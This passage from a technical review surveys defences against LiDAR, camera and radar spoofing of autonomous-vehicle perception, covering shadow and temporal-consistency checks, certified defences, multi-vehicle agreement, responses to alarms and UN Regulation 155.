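where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h the object's height and H the height of the LiDAR. If the LiDAR is two metres above the road and the far side of a 1.5-metre-high car is eight metres away, the shadow is 24 metres long.

The software then looks for points within 20 centimetres of the ground in the object's shadow and calculates a score from them. Points close behind the object and near the middle of the shadow count most, since stray points are common at the edges. If the score is too high, a second classifier examines how the points cluster. A false object usually has many clusters of ordinary road points behind it, while a real object has few or none.

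The test used 600 scenes with a false car, pedestrian or cyclist five to eight metres ahead. The first step flagged 94% of the false objects and 6.9% of the real ones. If five real objects were nearby and errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of them in about 30% of scans. The second classifier, which was right about 96% of the time, can correct some of these errors.

Hau and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker adds points to a real object's shadow so that the software dismisses the object as false. The attack needed at least 200 points, the most they assumed an attacker could inject. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 into a VLP-16, so the test gives little assurance for that sensor. If a LiDAR records only the strongest return, a dense enough false object can also produce its own shadow, because each false point replaces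 the real one behind it. Hau and colleagues accepted that no defence of this kind would work against an attacker who could match the sensor's point density. Even against an attacker limited to 200 points, they relied on the check only within ten metres.

In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) reversed the idea, using shadows to find hidden objects. Their software searches for empty regions and then locates the objects that caused them, even if the neural network missed those objects. This suits attacks that fool the network but leave the shadow intact. The laser attacks that work on newer sensors scatter an object's points at random distances, and some could land in the shadow and make it harder to recognise.

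### Checking continuity over time

Real objects move continuously. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) was the first work to use this continuity to detect spoofed objects in LiDAR data. Its method, 3D-TC2, predicts how objects should move and compares the prediction with the detector's bounding boxes. These boxes are often inaccurate for small objects, so the later system ADoPT, by Cho and colleagues, compares the LiDAR points instead.

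ADoPT estimates how each cluster of points moved over the previous ten scans. It shifts the old points to their expected current positions and overlays the new scan. A cluster with both old and new points is treated as an object that was there before. If a cluster contains only new points, the object has appeared suddenly, and ADoPT raises an alarm.

On nuScenes data, with false objects of up to 200 points, ADoPT caught 97% of false cars, 98% of false cyclists and 95% of false pedestrians, and raised false alarms in 4.5% of normal scans. With sparser false cars of up to 64 points, it caught 85% and raised false alarms in 9.3% of scans. The team tuned the clustering separately for the two attacks, but a car wouldn't know in advance which settings to use. ADoPT still did far better than CARLO, which in these tests flagged 48% of scans with a dense false car and 47% of normal scans.

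ADoPT's 4.5% false-alarm rate is high for a sensor that scans ten times a second, because it would produce a false alarm about every two seconds if the errors were independent. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds to process a scan, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

Cho and colleagues did not test ADoPT against an attacker who knows the defence, and each of their attacks lasted only one scan. If a false object stays in place, its earlier points become part of the history that ADoPT uses for comparison. To prevent this, they suggest deleting suspicious points immediately, but that would be difficult with a two-second delay because about 20 more scans arrive in the meantime.

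Some neural networks combine several scans before they detect objects. *ATLAS* compared two versions of one detector, CenterPoint, on altered Waymo recordings. In these tests, using four scans instead of one helped against attacks that hid cars but not against attacks that added false ones. When the attack added a false car of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road, it succeeded 32% of the time against the single-scan version and 45% against the four-scan version. When the attack hid cars with a simulated laser that affected a 60-degree sector, it succeeded 77% of the time against one scan and 59% against four.

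The four-scan version still relied mostly on the newest scan. In another removal test, its miss rate rose from zero to about 47% after one altered scan and to about 90% after four. One clean scan then lowered the rate to about 15%, even though the other three scans were altered.

*ATLAS* also gives a different detector a memory of which parts of the scene should be occupied, and compares that memory with each new scan before detection. The success rate of the 60-degree removal attack fell from 87% to 82%, but injection attacks succeeded about three percentage points more often. Neither attack was designed to defeat the memory.

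### Comparing camera, LiDAR and radar

To compare sensors, the software first corrects for their different positions and recording times, then matches the objects they report. The harder step is deciding what it means when one sensor reports an object and another doesn't. Suppose the LiDAR reports a car 30 metres ahead in daylight, and the camera detects nothing. If the camera misses 2% of such cars and correctly reports nothing in 99% of cases without one, it is about 50 times as likely to report nothing when there is no car as when there is one. At 80 metres at night, the camera might miss 60% of cars. The ratio would then be less than two, and the same disagreement would be very weak evidence of an attack.

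*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records which sensor detected each of about 400,000 objects and uses the results to estimate how far each sensor can be trusted at each location. The labels come from a single pair of detectors and cover missed objects but not false detections. An attacker can also target a sensor where it is normally reliable, so a low past error rate doesn't rule out an attack.

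A network that fuses the data internally may not make this comparison. *ATLAS* tested one camera-LiDAR network, LoGoNet, and altered only the LiDAR data. When the simulated attack removed every point in a 20-degree sector, LoGoNet was counted as missing every targeted car, even though the cars were still in the camera image. The test counted a car as missed unless the predicted box overlapped the real one by at least 70%, so LoGoNet may have detected some of the cars but misjudged their distance. When the attack added false cars, LoGoNet did slightly worse than the single-scan CenterPoint, which used LiDAR alone (37% against 32%, in the test with the most points at a fixed place).

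*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion networks by altering camera images in eight ways and radar points in three. Even moderate changes to the images severely degraded object detection and distance estimation, although the radar data were intact. The radar changes usually did less harm. The study recommends that future designs estimate each sensor's reliability while driving and check whether the sensors agree.

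Researchers have already attacked the comparison between sensors. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false LiDAR points behind a real car, where the camera image didn't contradict them. A radar might expose this attack because it measures distance directly and could still detect the real car at its true position. The attacker would then have to falsify the radar data too, which is harder but possible.

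### Training fused networks on attacks

Adversarial training tries to make the network itself resist such inputs. For a camera-LiDAR network, it means solving

minimise over θ: average of max L(θ; x + a, p + b)

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, x the image, p the point cloud and L the error. The changes a and b have separate limits. Each training step searches for the changes that cause the largest error, then adjusts θ to reduce that error. The training therefore simulates an attacker who knows the network, but only one who uses the types and sizes of change that the designer included.

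There is little evidence that adversarial training protects networks that fuse sensor data. Cao and colleagues tested it against their altered objects but retrained only the camera network, and an altered bench still usually fooled the system. Zhang and colleagues list adversarial training among the common ways to strengthen driving networks, but consider attacks that adapt to such defences a significant remaining problem.

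Ordinary training may also make a network easier to attack. Developers often copy cars from one LiDAR scan and paste them into others to give the network more examples. The pasted cars may lack a proper shadow or stand where another object should hide them. *ATLAS* suggests that this may teach networks to accept injected cars, which would explain why the better detectors were easier to fool. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and comparing networks trained with and without pasted cars would test it better.

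### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result, even if the attacker knows the defence. Its value depends on those limits. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera-LiDAR detection of a car ahead when that car turns by up to 30 degrees or its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres. The certificate doesn't cover false laser points or a pattern on the car.

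The method extends randomised smoothing to two sensors, but takes the median confidence over the noisy copies instead of a vote. The team tests closely spaced angles and then has to cover the angles in between. If M_x and M_p are limits on how much the image and point cloud can differ from those at a tested angle, and σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels, the relevant share is

q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

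where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With M_x = 0.1, M_p = 0.075 and both noise levels at 0.25, q is 0.31. The median confidence at every angle in between is then at least as high as the lowest 31st percentile among the tested angles. If that percentile is above 0.8, the car counts as certifiably detected.

The team used 62 simulated scenes for each type of movement. The table gives the share of scenes in which the method could guarantee a confident detection and the share in which it could guarantee a box that overlapped the real car by at least half.

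| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: detection | Rotation: box | Distance: detection | Distance: box |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only CLOCs had a guarantee in every column, so fusion can help, but FocalsConv combined the same two sensors and had no guarantee for changes in distance. The added noise can also make a detector worse. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, CLOCs detected the car confidently in every scene without noise, but in only half of them with it.

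Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, set limits that are closer to sensor spoofing. The attacker knows the whole model and can change a limited number of elements in each input to any value. An element might be one pixel of a camera image or of a LiDAR depth image. The defence runs the network on many small random selections of elements and takes the most common answer. If the attacker changes r₁ of n₁ camera elements and r₂ of n₂ LiDAR elements, a selection of k₁ and k₂ elements avoids all the changes with a probability of about

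q = (1 − r₁/n₁)^k₁ × (1 − r₂/n₂)^k₂

The attack can't affect those selections, so the answer is safe if its lead over the runner-up, as a share of all selections, is more than 2(1 − q).

Suppose each input has 100,000 elements, the defence picks 100 from each, and the attacker changes 200 in each. Then q is 0.67, and the answer is safe if it leads by more than 66 percentage points. If the attacker instead changes 6,000 LiDAR elements, the number of false points in the strongest VLP-16 attack, q falls below 0.002. The guarantee would then require a lead of more than 100 points, which is impossible. Picking fewer elements would tolerate more changes but give the network less information. Wang and colleagues tested the method on finding the road surface, where it outperformed an earlier certified defence designed for a single type of input. They did not test it on detecting cars or pedestrians.

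### Agreement among several vehicles

In collaborative perception, cars share sensor data, or features that their neural networks extract from the data, and each car combines what it receives with its own. An attacker beside one car may not be able to falsify what the other cars sense. However, sharing also makes a new kind of attack possible. *CP-Guard+* (2025) notes that a malicious participant can send features with small, calculated changes that severely degrade the other cars' perception.

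One defence is to look for a group of cars whose data agree. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a method called ROBOSAC picks random groups of neighbours, combines their data and compares the result with what the car perceives alone. If the two are close enough, it treats the group as honest. With N neighbours, m of them malicious, a random group of s contains no attacker with probability

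C(N − m, s)/C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five neighbours, one attacker and groups of three, this is 40%, and nine random tries find an honest group about 99% of the time. With two attackers, the probability is only 10%, and it takes 44 tries. CP-Guard+ tries to avoid this repeated computation by detecting malicious data directly from the shared features.

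*CP-uniGuard* (2025) also uses the car's own perception as the reference for checking neighbours' reports, with a threshold that adapts to recent data. This reference is weakest in the situations where the car most needs its neighbours' help. If a building hides a junction, the car has no view of its own to compare with a neighbour's report. If someone is spoofing the car's own LiDAR, the car might reject honest neighbours who contradict the false data.

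In *GCP*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called blind area confusion to defeat defences that look for outliers at a single moment. Their own defence, GCP, also checks whether reported movement is consistent over time in areas where the car has low confidence. It then combines the evidence using a statistical test that limits the expected share of false accusations. GCP's detection quality was up to 34.69% better than that of the best earlier defences under the new attack, and 5% to 8% better under other attacks. Because the new attack was designed against the earlier defences, these figures don't measure how well GCP would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

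Defences that rely on agreement among vehicles assume that most participants are honest and that each is a separate car. Digital signatures don't guarantee this, because an attacker with several sets of credentials could pose as several cars and win a vote. The cars also need accurate positions to place the objects they detect on a shared map. If a GPS spoofer affects all the cars on a street, they may agree on the wrong positions.

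### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the car could stop using the suspect sensor. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) found that adding data from a faulty sensor can give worse results than using one good sensor alone. Its method instead gives unreliable camera data less weight. In tests with ordinary sensor failures, not attacks, the method's score for identifying objects in LiDAR scans fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an earlier fusion method. An attacker could trigger the alarm to make the car discard a working sensor. In the two-sensor example, if the software accepts reports from either sensor, losing one raises the miss rate from 1% to 10%.

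A car that slows down has more time to collect evidence and needs less distance to stop. With half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 10 metres from 30 km/h. If its remaining sensors are reliable only up to 15 metres, it can still drive safely at the lower speed. A false alarm then delays the car but doesn't leave it standing in traffic.

Stopping is safest if the car can no longer tell where it is or what is ahead, but then anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop the car. An attacker may not need to falsify sensor data. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier research in which ordinary objects placed at chosen spots made planning software brake or detour unnecessarily. They also suggest that a series of false objects could hold a car at a junction indefinitely, though they did not test this. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised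 driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

The car can also ask a remote operator, who may recognise from the camera image that a supposed wall isn't there. This requires enough staff and a working radio link, which an attacker could jam. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. The driverless taxi company Waymo said its cars had sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to congestion. A false signal that affected many cars at once could presumably cause a similar backlog.

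A sensible design would match the car's response to the danger. If sensors briefly conflict about a distant object, the car might only need to slow down, but a persistent conflict about an object in its path might justify braking. Zhang and colleagues recommend assessing risk in real time so that the car can devote more of its defences to dangerous situations.

### Approval rules and what operators disclose

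UN Regulation No. 155, which took effect in 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must show that it has processes for finding and treating risks throughout a vehicle's life, then assess and test each vehicle type. It must also monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to publish these reports.

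The regulation lists false messages from an impersonator as a threat, with satellite navigation and V2X as examples. The listed remedy is for the vehicle to check that messages are authentic and unaltered, which is possible with signed V2X messages but not with ordinary civilian GPS signals. If that remedy isn't sufficient, a manufacturer may use another suitable measure, such as comparing GPS with the car's motion sensors. The regulation's example of falsifying sensor readings is holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor, which is very different from firing laser pulses at a LiDAR.

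The regulation sets no maximum success rate for spoofing and no standard test with false LiDAR points. Manufacturers choose what to test largely from their own risk assessments, so an approved car may not have been tested against any of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

Operators have disclosed more about crashes than about interference with sensors. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to the road safety agency NHTSA, and Khan and Hasan cite 617 from July 2021 to May 2024. That total doesn't separate attacks from ordinary errors, and wouldn't include a car that stopped safely for a false object. Waymo has released the driving recordings that *ATLAS* used, but the *ATLAS* team had to add the attacks itself.
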